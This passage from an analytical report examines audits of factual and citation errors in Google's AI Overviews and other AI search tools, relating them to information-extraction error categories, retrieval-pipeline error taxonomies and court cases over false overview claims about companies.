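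The unsupported share could also be lower than reported, because the auditors did not download pages from sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which received about 14% of the citations. A claim that came from a Facebook post could therefore count as unsupported. Xu and colleagues found that 5,658 of the incorrect and omitted claims were in overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

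That is too generous even as a best case. The auditors labeled roughly 1,400 of the 5,658 claims "incorrect", meaning that a page they did read contradicted the claim. A supporting Facebook post would only make these claims ambiguous, and ambiguous claims still count toward the 11.0%. Removing only the omitted claims lowers the 11.0% to about 6.7%.

A claim supported by a Facebook post can still be false. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua scheduled for later that night. The overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post by a satirical sports account supported this. An audit that skips Facebook would have marked the claim as unsupported, while a more thorough one might have found support for it.

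Some weather claims were wrongly counted as unsupported because the overviews took temperatures and forecasts from Google's live data, and the numbers had changed by the time the auditors downloaded the cited pages, often hours or days later. As a result, only 48% of claims in the Climate category counted as supported. But that category had just 128 overviews, so leaving it out would lower the overall share of unsupported claims only to about 10.3%, assuming those overviews contained an average number of claims.

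### Sorting the claims by extraction error

The five labels describe how a claim relates to its sources, not what kind of mistake it contains. The examples Xu and colleagues give for four of the labels can also be sorted into the categories used in information extraction.

| Label | Claim in the overview | What the cited pages had | Extraction category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That end time for the 2025 ceremony, and the usual length | Relation conflation, or a sensible inference |
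| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another | Possible source error |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit | Relation conflation |
| Omitted | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | Other sellers, but not AXS | Fabrication if false, source misattribution if true |

The Artemis claim has the right participants but the wrong relation between them, like the triple in which Google's extraction system listed a book's author as its editor. A type constraint would not catch the error, because spacecraft can orbit moons. The time in the Oscars claim may come from the wrong year's ceremony, but the audit counts the claim as supported.

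The labelling model had instructions to check that each number or date belonged to the right entity and to mark swapped values, one form of relation conflation, as incorrect. Many relation conflations should therefore be among the 2,609 incorrect claims, although the published totals don't separate them. Others may be among the omitted claims. For example, if the cited pages mentioned Marie Curie's work in Paris but not her birthplace, "born in Paris" could count as omitted.

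Like the MUC scoring of 1993, the audit has no separate label for type violations, so it gives no estimate of how often AI Overviews state impossible kinds of fact.

### Correct answers with poor support

An auditor needs questions with known answers to measure whether claims are true as well as whether sources support them, because a supported claim can be false and an unsupported one can be true. The AI company Oumi did this for the *New York Times*, running 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

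The share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. But *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives the same percentages as shares of all answers, correct or not, to 158 questions that Oumi could compare between the two models. In that case, the shares of correct answers without full support would be about 42% and 60%. In a larger sample of 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews, 842 of the 1,472 correct answers, or 57%, had at least one unsupported claim. The February figure therefore seems fairly reliable, but the size of the increase depends on the small sample.

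An answer failed if it contained even one unsupported detail. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported, compared with 89% in the audit by Xu and colleagues. Oumi checked the claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a fact stated elsewhere on the same page could count as unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims, which Webb calls hallucinations, may have been true.

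Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. In reply to the first objection, Webb says that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a version that Google corrected differ by no more than about three percentage points. The second objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that a question could enter SimpleQA only if at least one AI model had got it wrong. Ordinary searches are probably easier. However, Oumi's accuracy score covers only the answer to the question, so a false detail elsewhere in the overview doesn't lower it.

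Some of the wrong answers resemble extraction errors. Asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. If the site mentions both rivers, this is a relation conflation. Asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google cited the organisation's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction.

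Failing to find a relation stated in the text was also the most common error in the TACRED table. An extraction system that makes this mistake normally stores nothing, but the overview made a false statement as a result.

### How many wrong answers an hour?

News reports multiplied Oumi's error rate by the number of Google searches. The technology site TechSpot arrived at more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. The calculation is

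wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share with an overview × share of overviews that are wrong

Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour. Ten percent of that is 57 million, so the headline is based on the assumption that every search produces an overview.

| Share of searches with an overview | Where the share comes from | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour |
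|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumption behind the headline | 10% | 57 million |
| 51.5% | Real users' queries, tested by Grossman and colleagues in December 2025 | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | Trending queries, tested by Xu and colleagues in March and April 2026 | 9% | 7 million |

Grossman and colleagues found overviews for only 8.1% of the trending queries they tried, but for 51.5% of a sample they consider representative, so 26 million is a better estimate than 7 million. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumes that half of all searches have an overview and gets almost the same result, 616 million a day, or about 26 million an hour.

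The error rate is now the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has measured it on a representative sample of searches, and the 9% comes from questions chosen for their difficulty. If the true rate were 3%, the middle estimate would fall to about 9 million an hour.

### Wrong sources and invented links

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. In February 2025, its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, reports that more than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts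 to the wrong source.

An ordinary Google search returned the right article among the first three results for every excerpt. Some publishers had blocked some of the tools from reading their sites, but the tools could have declined to answer in those cases. ChatGPT never declined, misidentified 134 articles, and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

The 60% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary answers cite the wrong page. Few people search by pasting in an excerpt and asking where it came from, and an answer engine that writes from a retrieved page already has that page's address.

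The test did reveal an error with no close equivalent in information extraction. In 154 of its 200 responses, Grok 3 cited addresses that led to error pages, and some of those addresses were invented. An extraction system can credit a fact to the wrong page, but only to one it processed, whereas a language model can write an address that never existed, in the same way that it writes any other text. Such errors seem to be rare in AI Overviews, presumably because Google takes the links from its search index. Of the pages that Xu and colleagues tried to download, fewer than 1% yielded no text.

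Later in 2025, 22 public broadcasters tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 2,709 answers in 14 languages. Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities, and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

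Gemini often attributed claims to a broadcaster and then linked to a different organisation or to nothing. The questions may have encouraged this, because each one asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The 72% may therefore be too high for questions without that request. The journalists also rated products that compete with their employers for readers, although many of their examples are easy to check against the cited page.

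Several are relation conflations:

- ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a description of the Ukraine minerals deal that his economy minister had given, although the cited page named her correctly.
- Gemini said that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The cited White House page said that the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

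Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. A type constraint would not catch this error, because it requires only that the pope be a person. A rule that the current holder of an office must be alive would catch it.

AI search answers also lose attribution, as ReVerb did when it turned the astronomers' belief into a fact about the earth. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview in which the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra gave this as his view. The journalists found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of the answers.

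Other errors are ones an extractor would not normally make. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Perplexity attributed a quotation about a strike by refuse collectors to Birmingham City Council, but the journalists could not find the quotation anywhere. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and stated that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. As in the Yo-Yo Ma example, the system treated a failure to find information as evidence that something hadn't happened.

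In a smaller 2024 study, *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues at Salesforce examined what users found wrong with answer engines. With 21 participants, they identified 16 limitations in tools such as Perplexity and Bing Chat, according to Everything-PR's *Salesforce Audit* (2026). Grossman and colleagues mention the study's findings that the tools often picked information selectively and often credited it to the wrong source. Such a small group can reveal kinds of problems that an auditor hadn't thought to count, but not how common they are.

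### A much higher rate for health questions

The newest of these audits reached a very different result from Xu and colleagues. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google between September 16 and 18, 2026, and got overviews for 96.4% of them. They used Oumi's public checking model, HallOumi, to compare each statement with the pages cited for it. The model rated 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported. After correcting for the model's strictness, they estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

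One unsupported statement in an overview was an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. None of the cited pages contained that instruction. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation, and these are not included in the 56.7%.

| Audit | Date of test | Systems and models | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | February 2025 | Eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Gemini and Grok 3 | Misidentifying an article | Over 60% of queries |
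| BBC/EBU | May and June 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity | A significant sourcing problem | 31% of answers |
| Webb | February 2026 | AI Overviews with Gemini 3 | No support in the linked passages | 33% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | March and April 2026 | AI Overviews, probably with Gemini 3 | No support, or conflict, in the cited pages | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | AI Overviews, Gemini version not stated | No support in the pages cited for that statement | About 43% of cited statements |

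The two tests from 2025 used models several generations behind those of late 2026. The table can't show a trend because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things. The best evidence of change comes from the BBC, which ran similar tests six months apart and found that the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%.

The gap between 11% and 43% is harder to explain, since both audits tested AI Overviews in the same year. The health topic is probably not the reason, because in the audit by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims, more than in any other category, though that category had only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues asked long questions, averaging 44 words, and many described complicated medical situations. Yet even before the correction, support fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for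 the most complex.

Differences in how the studies checked statements probably account for more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages cited for that statement. Agnoli and colleagues could also fail a statement with two facts if only one was unsupported, whereas Xu and colleagues would have split it into two claims. HallOumi's strictness is only part of the explanation, because people who checked 100 of the health statements by hand still found no support for 33.

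### One mistake, several labels

Suppose an AI Overview says that Marie Curie was born in Paris. Xu and colleagues could have given this false claim almost any of their five labels, depending on which pages Google cited.

| What went wrong | Pages cited | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the sentence about Warsaw | The page with that sentence | Incorrect |
| The model answered from memory | A page about her laboratory that gives no birthplace | Omitted |
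| The model merged her with the nurse of the same name | Pages about both women | Ambiguous |
| The model merged her with the nurse of the same name | Only the page about the nurse | Possibly clear |

The last row is the most worrying because an entity conflation counts as a supported claim if the checker fails to notice that the page describes a different Marie Curie. Such an audit could therefore miss some errors of the kind that entity linking caused in Google's extraction system.

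The links may not show what the model read. Webb says that Oumi had to assume the linked passages were what Gemini had received, because Google doesn't reveal the full input. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that better-supported overviews were no more accurate or complete (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations 39.2%.

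Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be out of date, that Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or that the system may write the answer before looking for matching pages. To tell these apart, someone would have to ask Gemini the same questions with and without retrieved pages. An outsider can't switch off retrieval in AI Overviews, but researchers who build their own retrieval pipelines can control what the model reads and record where each answer goes wrong.

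## Error labels inside retrieval-augmented pipelines

Leung and colleagues recorded how their pipeline split each document, which passages it retrieved, which of those the reranker kept and what the model wrote. This let them trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it. Most of their results come from the English part of DragonBall, a set of 3,108 questions about artificially generated company reports, court judgments and medical records. A small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o judged 832 of them (27%) to be wrong.

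### Sixteen types of error

| Stage | Error types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking, underchunking, context mismatch | A passage began just after the sentence that described Sunrise Holidays' new platform as an online booking platform, so the answer said that the documents didn't specify it |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval, low relevance, semantic drift | A question asked how two companies had raised money, but all the top-ranked passages were about one of them |
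| Reranking | Low recall, low precision | The search found H. Price's eight-year prison sentence, but the reranker dropped that passage, and the answer gave G. Torres's four years as the longer sentence |
| Generation | Misinterpretation, fabricated content, parametric overreliance, incomplete answer, numerical error, wrong order of events, true statement that doesn't address the question, answer given where the system should have declined | The model wrongly combined facts about two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward |

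Context mismatch occurs when splitting a document separates a passage from words it depends on, as when the typhoon passage referred only to "the country". Misinterpretation occurs when the model misuses or misrepresents the passages it received.

The last example in the table is a misinterpretation. The question was what sentences two courts had given Ruiz and Ward. Ruiz got five years and Ward got four. The system answered that Ward got four years and that Ruiz "has the right to appeal this judgment within 30 days". As written, "this judgment" refers to Ward's, so the answer gives Ruiz the right to appeal Ward's sentence.

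This is a relation conflation. The two people, the judgment and the right of appeal presumably appear in the retrieved passages, but the answer joins them wrongly. It isn't an entity conflation, because Ruiz and Ward are still different people in the answer. A type constraint wouldn't rule it out, since a person can appeal against a judgment.

### More misreading than fabrication

Leung and colleagues repeated the test on the Chinese part of DragonBall and on CLAPnq, a set of 4,946 questions with answers in Wikipedia.

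| Label | DragonBall, English | DragonBall, Chinese | CLAPnq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed retrieval | 229 | 296 | 180 |
| Context mismatch | 207 | 185 | 0 |
| Misinterpretation | 178 | 213 | 607 |
| Low recall in reranking | 53 | 378 | 23 |
| Fabricated content | 34 | 93 | 87 |
| All other types | 131 | 119 | 325 |
| Total | 832 | 1,284 | 1,222 |

The mix of errors depends heavily on the documents. CLAPnq has no context mismatches because people had already cut its articles into self-contained passages. But misinterpretation is two to seven times as common as fabrication in all three columns.

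Misinterpretation is a broader category than relation conflation, so the 178 isn't a count of mixed-up facts. It does suggest that when this pipeline's model had the right passages and still failed, it usually misinterpreted them and rarely invented information.

### How far to trust the labels

People labelled only 406 of the 832 answers, and confirmed that 377 were wrong. The counts in the table come from RAGEC, Leung and colleagues' automatic classifier, which runs mainly on GPT-4o mini. RAGEC agreed with the annotators on the stage of the error in 57.8% of cases (kappa 0.41, with about 28% agreement expected by chance), and on the type of error in only 40.3%.

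Simpler methods did worse. Asking the model to choose among all 16 types in one step gave 41.1% agreement on stages and 31.1% on types. Another version checked the stages in order, starting with chunking, and agreed on 47.5% of stages, but it correctly identified no chunking errors. A harmful split is hard to recognize without seeing what happened to the passage afterwards.

RAGEC used the label "context mismatch" more often than the annotators did and "missed retrieval" less often, so its count of 207 for the first is probably too high and its count of 229 for the second too low. It also attributed too many errors to generation, and its rules help explain why. RAGEC labels an error as a generation error whenever more than half of the relevant passages reached the model. If a question about two defendants needs three passages and the model gets two, the error is attributed to generation,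 even if the missing passage gave the sentence one defendant received. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the label "not extracted" applies only if all the required evidence was in the prompt.

The gap between misinterpretation and fabrication looks more reliable. RAGEC labelled each error ten times, and the published counts include its most frequent and second most frequent labels. In the English test, fabrication was the most frequent label for 34 errors and the second most frequent for another 37. Even counting both, fabrication accounts for at most 71 errors, far below the 178 for misinterpretation. The same calculation gives the same order in the other two tests. However, these counts don't rule out a consistent bias towards misinterpretation. Even where all ten runs agreed, as they did for 388 of the 832 errors, the model could have made the same mistake each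 time.

### Fixing the early stages

Leung and colleagues then used the counts to decide what to fix. They split documents at sentence boundaries instead of after a fixed number of tokens, retrieved more passages and gave the model more of them. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%.

Generation's share of the errors rose from 32.7% to 53.9%, mostly because other errors became rarer. The number of generation errors hardly changed, from 272 to 288. Misinterpretations fell from 178 to 164, and fabrications rose from 34 to 53. Some questions that had failed because a passage was missing probably now failed during generation. Passing on more passages also makes it easier to meet RAGEC's "more than half" rule, so more errors are counted as generation errors.

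The human labels can be used to roughly correct RAGEC's counts. Of the 122 annotated errors that RAGEC assigned to generation, human annotators assigned 62 to generation, 40 to retrieval, and 10 each to chunking and reranking. Redistributing every stage's errors in this way gives the adjusted counts below.

| Stage | Before repair | After repair | Before, adjusted | After, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
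| Chunking | 239 (29%) | 88 (16%) | 197 (24%) | 92 (17%) |
| Retrieval | 262 (31%) | 130 (24%) | 349 (42%) | 214 (40%) |
| Reranking | 59 (7%) | 28 (5%) | 85 (10%) | 52 (10%) |
| Generation | 272 (33%) | 288 (54%) | 201 (24%) | 176 (33%) |

An engineer reading the raw counts after the repair would work on the generator next, but on the adjusted counts, retrieval is still the biggest problem. The adjustment assumes that RAGEC confuses the stages in the same way before and after the repair. That may well be wrong, but relying on the raw counts means assuming that RAGEC doesn't confuse the stages at all, which is less plausible.

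The fall from 832 to 534 depends only on GPT-4o's judgement of which answers were wrong, not on the stage labels. People confirmed that judgement for 92.9% of the answers they checked.

### Newer pipelines and planted faults

In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) extended this taxonomy and applied it to five open-source pipelines. The models that generated the answers ranged from Llama 3 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers labelled every faulty stage in all 1,500 runs, including runs that ended in a correct answer, instead of choosing one stage for each wrong answer.

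Of the 357 wrong answers, 252 (71%) had a fault somewhere before the generator. Leung and colleagues' annotators placed a similar share of errors before generation, 284 of 377 (75%), although the pipelines and most of the questions were different. A run could have faults at several stages, and the generator was the stage most often at fault, in 329 runs compared with 227 for the retriever. Only 97 of the wrong answers had a fault in the generator alone.

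Of 551 runs with at least one fault, 202 still gave a correct answer. For example, a search might miss the passage that explains what GDPR stands for, but the model might answer correctly without it. In an answer engine, this could produce the correct but unsupported answers that Oumi found in AI Overviews.

These labels also came from models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each labelled the runs, given the correct answer and the evidence, and a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, settled 367 of the 1,500 runs. Naveed and colleagues also built a detector, RAGLog, that works without reference answers. For wrong answers with a labelled fault, it found the earliest faulty stage 78% of the time. RAGEC scored much lower, at 57.8%, but it had to match labels from people rather than from other models.

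Planting a fault avoids part of this problem because the experimenter knows the fault's location. Naveed and colleagues altered single steps in running pipelines, using questions that had previously caused no fault. In 150 runs, they surrounded the right passage with passages about similar entities. The judges found a fault in the generator in only 33 of these runs, and 17 of the 33 ended in a wrong answer. These figures are probably too high, because the selection favoured runs in which the planted fault had an effect.

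Swapping the name in the search query for a similar one led to wrong answers more often, in 10 of 16 runs. Sixteen runs is a very small sample, but the result makes sense. A model can still pick the right name from several similar ones, but a search for the wrong person may not return the right one at all.

Finding the faulty step gets harder when a system searches several times. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known points in a system that makes up to three rounds of searches. One diagnostic method was right 91% of the time when the fault was in the first round and never when it was in the second or third, because it attributed 96% of all failures to the first round. For the later rounds, a model acting as judge and a test based on repairing individual rounds found 25% to 48% of the faults.

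### Labels for the wrong part of a sentence

Researchers had earlier developed labels that describe the error in a sentence, regardless of which step caused it. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had crowd workers label 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. The researchers illustrate their categories with a text saying that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014.

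| FRANK label | False summary | Extraction category |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine | Relation conflation (wrong relation) |
| Entity error | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | Relation conflation (wrong participant) |
| Circumstance error | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | Relation conflation (date of another event) |
| Coreference error | "They" with nobody for it to refer to | Coreference error |
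| Out of article error | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | Fabrication, if false |

Entity errors also include swapped participants, labeled "inverted arguments" in the TACRED table. Entity errors were among the two most common categories in both news collections that Pagnoni and colleagues used. But when all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their kappa for the error category was only 0.39. The summarizers in the study predate today's language models, so their error rates are only of historical interest.

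In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) labelled the errors in 600 answers that ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models gave without retrieved pages. The six error labels are entity, relation, sentence, invented, subjective and unverifiable. Entity errors made up 42.7% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers, and relation errors made up 4.7%.

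Each label depends on the smallest correction that would make the sentence true, so relation errors may be less rare than the labels indicate. If changing one entity would be enough, the error is labeled an entity error. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is therefore an entity error, although an extraction researcher would say that the system had joined "born in" to the wrong city.

The setup in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to an answer engine. Six models wrote 17,790 responses from source material they were given, and human annotators marked the unsupported words. They labeled each error as a "conflict" if it contradicted the source or "baseless information" if it went beyond it, and as either evident or subtle.

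One answer marked as conflicting with its source clearly conflated two relations. The source said that 3D ultrasounds are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and give the best pictures between 24 and 30, but the answer recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Error rates varied widely between models. On question answering, GPT-4 had at least one marked error in 5% of its answers, and the smallest Llama 2 model had at least one in 52%.

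Niu and colleagues found baseless information to be much more common than conflict, whereas in RAGEC misinterpretation far outnumbered fabrication. Most of this difference probably comes from what each study counted. Niu and colleagues marked every unsupported detail in every answer, even a true one, while RAGEC labelled only answers that were wrong overall. If an answer gives a restaurant's correct opening hours and adds a true but unsupported detail, such as that it takes credit cards, Niu and colleagues would mark baseless information and RAGEC would record no error. Xu and colleagues also checked every claim in their audit, and found more claims that were missing from the cited pages than claims that contradicted them.

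### Why type violations disappear

Suppose a system has only the sentence about Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw and her work in Paris with Pierre, and it gives her a false birthplace. The table shows the labels three mistakes would probably receive.

| Taxonomy | "Born in Paris" (relation conflation) | "Born in Pierre" (type violation) | "Born in Vienna" (fabrication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Circumstance | Circumstance | Circumstance or out of article |
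| Mishra and colleagues | Entity | Entity | Entity |
| Niu and colleagues | Evident conflict | Evident conflict | Evident conflict |
| Leung and colleagues | Misinterpretation | Misinterpretation | Fabricated content |

None of the four taxonomies distinguishes an impossible birthplace from one that is merely wrong. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) lists the error types from earlier summarization studies, and the nearest to a type violation is "commonsense error", which could also cover many other absurdities. The published counts therefore can't be used to work out how many errors a type constraint would catch, and someone would have to apply the constraint to the labelled answers to find out.

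More recent taxonomies are finer. *InFi-Check* (2026) uses six error types for text that a model writes from a document. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) sorts errors in Arabic answers into five broad types and 22 narrow ones. It labels each faulty phrase separately, so one answer can be marked for both a wrong entity and an invented source. None of the broad types is specific to type violations. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) takes its categories from researchers who judged answers about their own papers.

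### Newer models as labellers

Newer models are much better at detecting errors than at identifying their type. *FRED* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on the six labels from Mishra and colleagues. Its F-measure was 89.7% for detecting errors of any kind but 67.2% for identifying entity errors. Phi-4, a small model trained for the task, averaged 79.8% across the labels.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a paper on conversation summaries, reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled with errors that changed a speaker's meaning, and suggests this is because the models tolerate changes in meaning that human annotators don't. If so, automatic labelling could undercount relation conflations, where every word may come from the source but the meaning is wrong.

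The human labels are not fully reliable either. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) used GPT-5 mini to look for errors in 6,461 outputs from six hand-labelled collections, including those of Niu and Mishra. It completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 phrases that people had marked as errors. GPT-5.4 then attributed 64% of those misses to mistakes by the human annotators. If it was right, about 16% of all the marked phrases were wrongly labelled. However, no expert checked GPT-5.4's verdicts, and it may make the same mistakes as GPT-5 mini because both models come from the same company.

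A Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth's labels scored 0.865 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, while the far newer GPT-5 mini scored 0.603. On another question-answering collection, the Llama 2 model scored 0.435 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.642. The Llama 2 model had probably learned, among other things, the particular way RAGTruth's annotators marked errors.

Annotators also differ on how much text to mark. In an example from *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, entities or whole sentences.

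### One symptom at two stages

The proportions in these studies don't apply to commercial answer engines. Naveed and colleagues' pipelines searched between 108 and 200 documents for each question set, while Google searches the web. Leung and colleagues left out failures caused by faults in the documents themselves, so their taxonomy doesn't cover errors that come from a source such as a satirical article about eating rocks. Their Llama 3 model is also far weaker than the Gemini models behind AI Overviews, so a larger share of the errors in AI Overviews might come from retrieval.

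Even with better models, the stage where an error occurs would still be different from its symptom in the answer. The retrieval example in the table of 16 types came from a question about large-scale financing at Vanguard Media Group and Energex. Vanguard had raised $100 million in capital, but the system answered that its financing activities included buying Silver Screen Studios for $200 million. If the passages included that purchase, the system gave a real deal the wrong relation to the company, which is a relation conflation like the one about Ruiz and Ward. Leung and colleagues classify the Vanguard answer as missed retrieval but the Ruiz answer as misinterpretation.

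## Court cases and other reports of mixed-up facts

A dispute over a damaging false claim in an AI Overview can leave a fuller record than an audit does. Court papers may quote the overview, describe the pages it cited and record what happened to the person or company afterwards. Until a court rules, though, these papers give only one side's account.

### Two Munich publishers and another company's scam

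On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating a list of claims about two publishing companies (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). One runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and the other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The claims had appeared in January in response to searches for the shop's name plus "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested adding.

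Two overviews, six days apart, began "Yes". The first stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices, and the second that there were signs of scams. Both described the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. Between them, they linked the publishers to other companies, accused them of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and described bills for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls that had never taken place.

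The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company. The court found that this article didn't mention the publishers, and that none of the linked pages connected them with the other companies. It also found that the billing claim had recognisably come from the law firm's article.

The billing claim is a relation conflation because the overview applied the article's statement about one company to another. Entity conflation may have caused this error. The overviews also stated that the publishers often changed their names, which a model might write if it mistook several companies for one. The citation was also a source misattribution, since the linked article warned about a different company.

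Some claims on the list may not have been mix-ups. Google pointed to bad reviews of Verlagshaus24, in which customers complained about subscriptions they had paid for but not received, unjustified payment reminders, and changes of name and web address. The court refused to treat posts by unknown reviewers as proof. Because the claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were true, and it hadn't. Some claims, such as that the publishers kept demanding money from people who had already paid, therefore count as untrue in this case even though the system may have taken them from real reviews of the right company.

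These were also interim proceedings, which require less proof than a full trial. The court treated the link to the other companies as false because the publishers had denied it in a sworn statement and Google had offered no specific evidence against their denial. The publishers lost on two other statements they had challenged. They hadn't shown that they didn't work with a certain debt collector, and the other statement didn't appear in either overview.

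Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, and that users could check the links. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they combined several pages into claims that appeared on none of them. It added that Google could have checked the overviews, at least by comparing them with the source pages. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison in their audit. This comparison should catch a connection that appears on none of the pages, but to catch the billing claim, the checker would also have to notice that the article was about a different company.

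By the time of the hearing, overviews for the same search included an explicit warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, so the system could evidently distinguish the two at least some of the time. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that there was no longer any danger of the old claims being repeated. The court disagreed, partly because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce them again.

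A Google spokesperson said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the company would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

### A lawsuit against other solar companies

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. In the complaint served with its *Summons* (2025), the company says that its employees found a false overview about it in September 2024. According to the overview, which cited four pages, Wolf River was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River.

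| Cited page | Wolf River's account of it |
|---|---|
| *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees for solar customers | Doesn't state that the attorney general is suing Wolf River |
| Customer review on Angie's List | Contains nothing about a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| Attorney general's announcement, April 2022 | Lists ten parties to the lawsuit and never mentions Wolf River |
| KROC News article, April 2022 | Names four solar sellers and three lenders, and never mentions Wolf River |

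The marketing news site PPC Land reports that none of the four sources mentioned Wolf River, but Wolf River itself claims this for only two of them. If the other two did mention it, the model may have combined Wolf River's name from some pages with the lawsuit from others.

Wolf River calls the claims fabricated. In extraction terms, the main one is a relation conflation, because the lawsuit was real but the overview named the wrong company as the defendant. The models that Alt and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake when they identified Dayana Rodrigues as the wife of Samudio instead of Bruno. Those models confused people within a single sentence, whereas the overview seems to have mixed up facts from several pages.

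The details varied between searches. One overview dated the lawsuit to April 2022. Another dated it to March 2024 and listed Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although Wolf River says it doesn't lend money. A third mentioned court settlements that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. Because there was no single triple to delete, Google had to stop the same mistake from recurring in answers to many different searches.

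Google said that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it had acted quickly to fix the problem. But PPC Land reports that on November 11, 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim about the attorney general.

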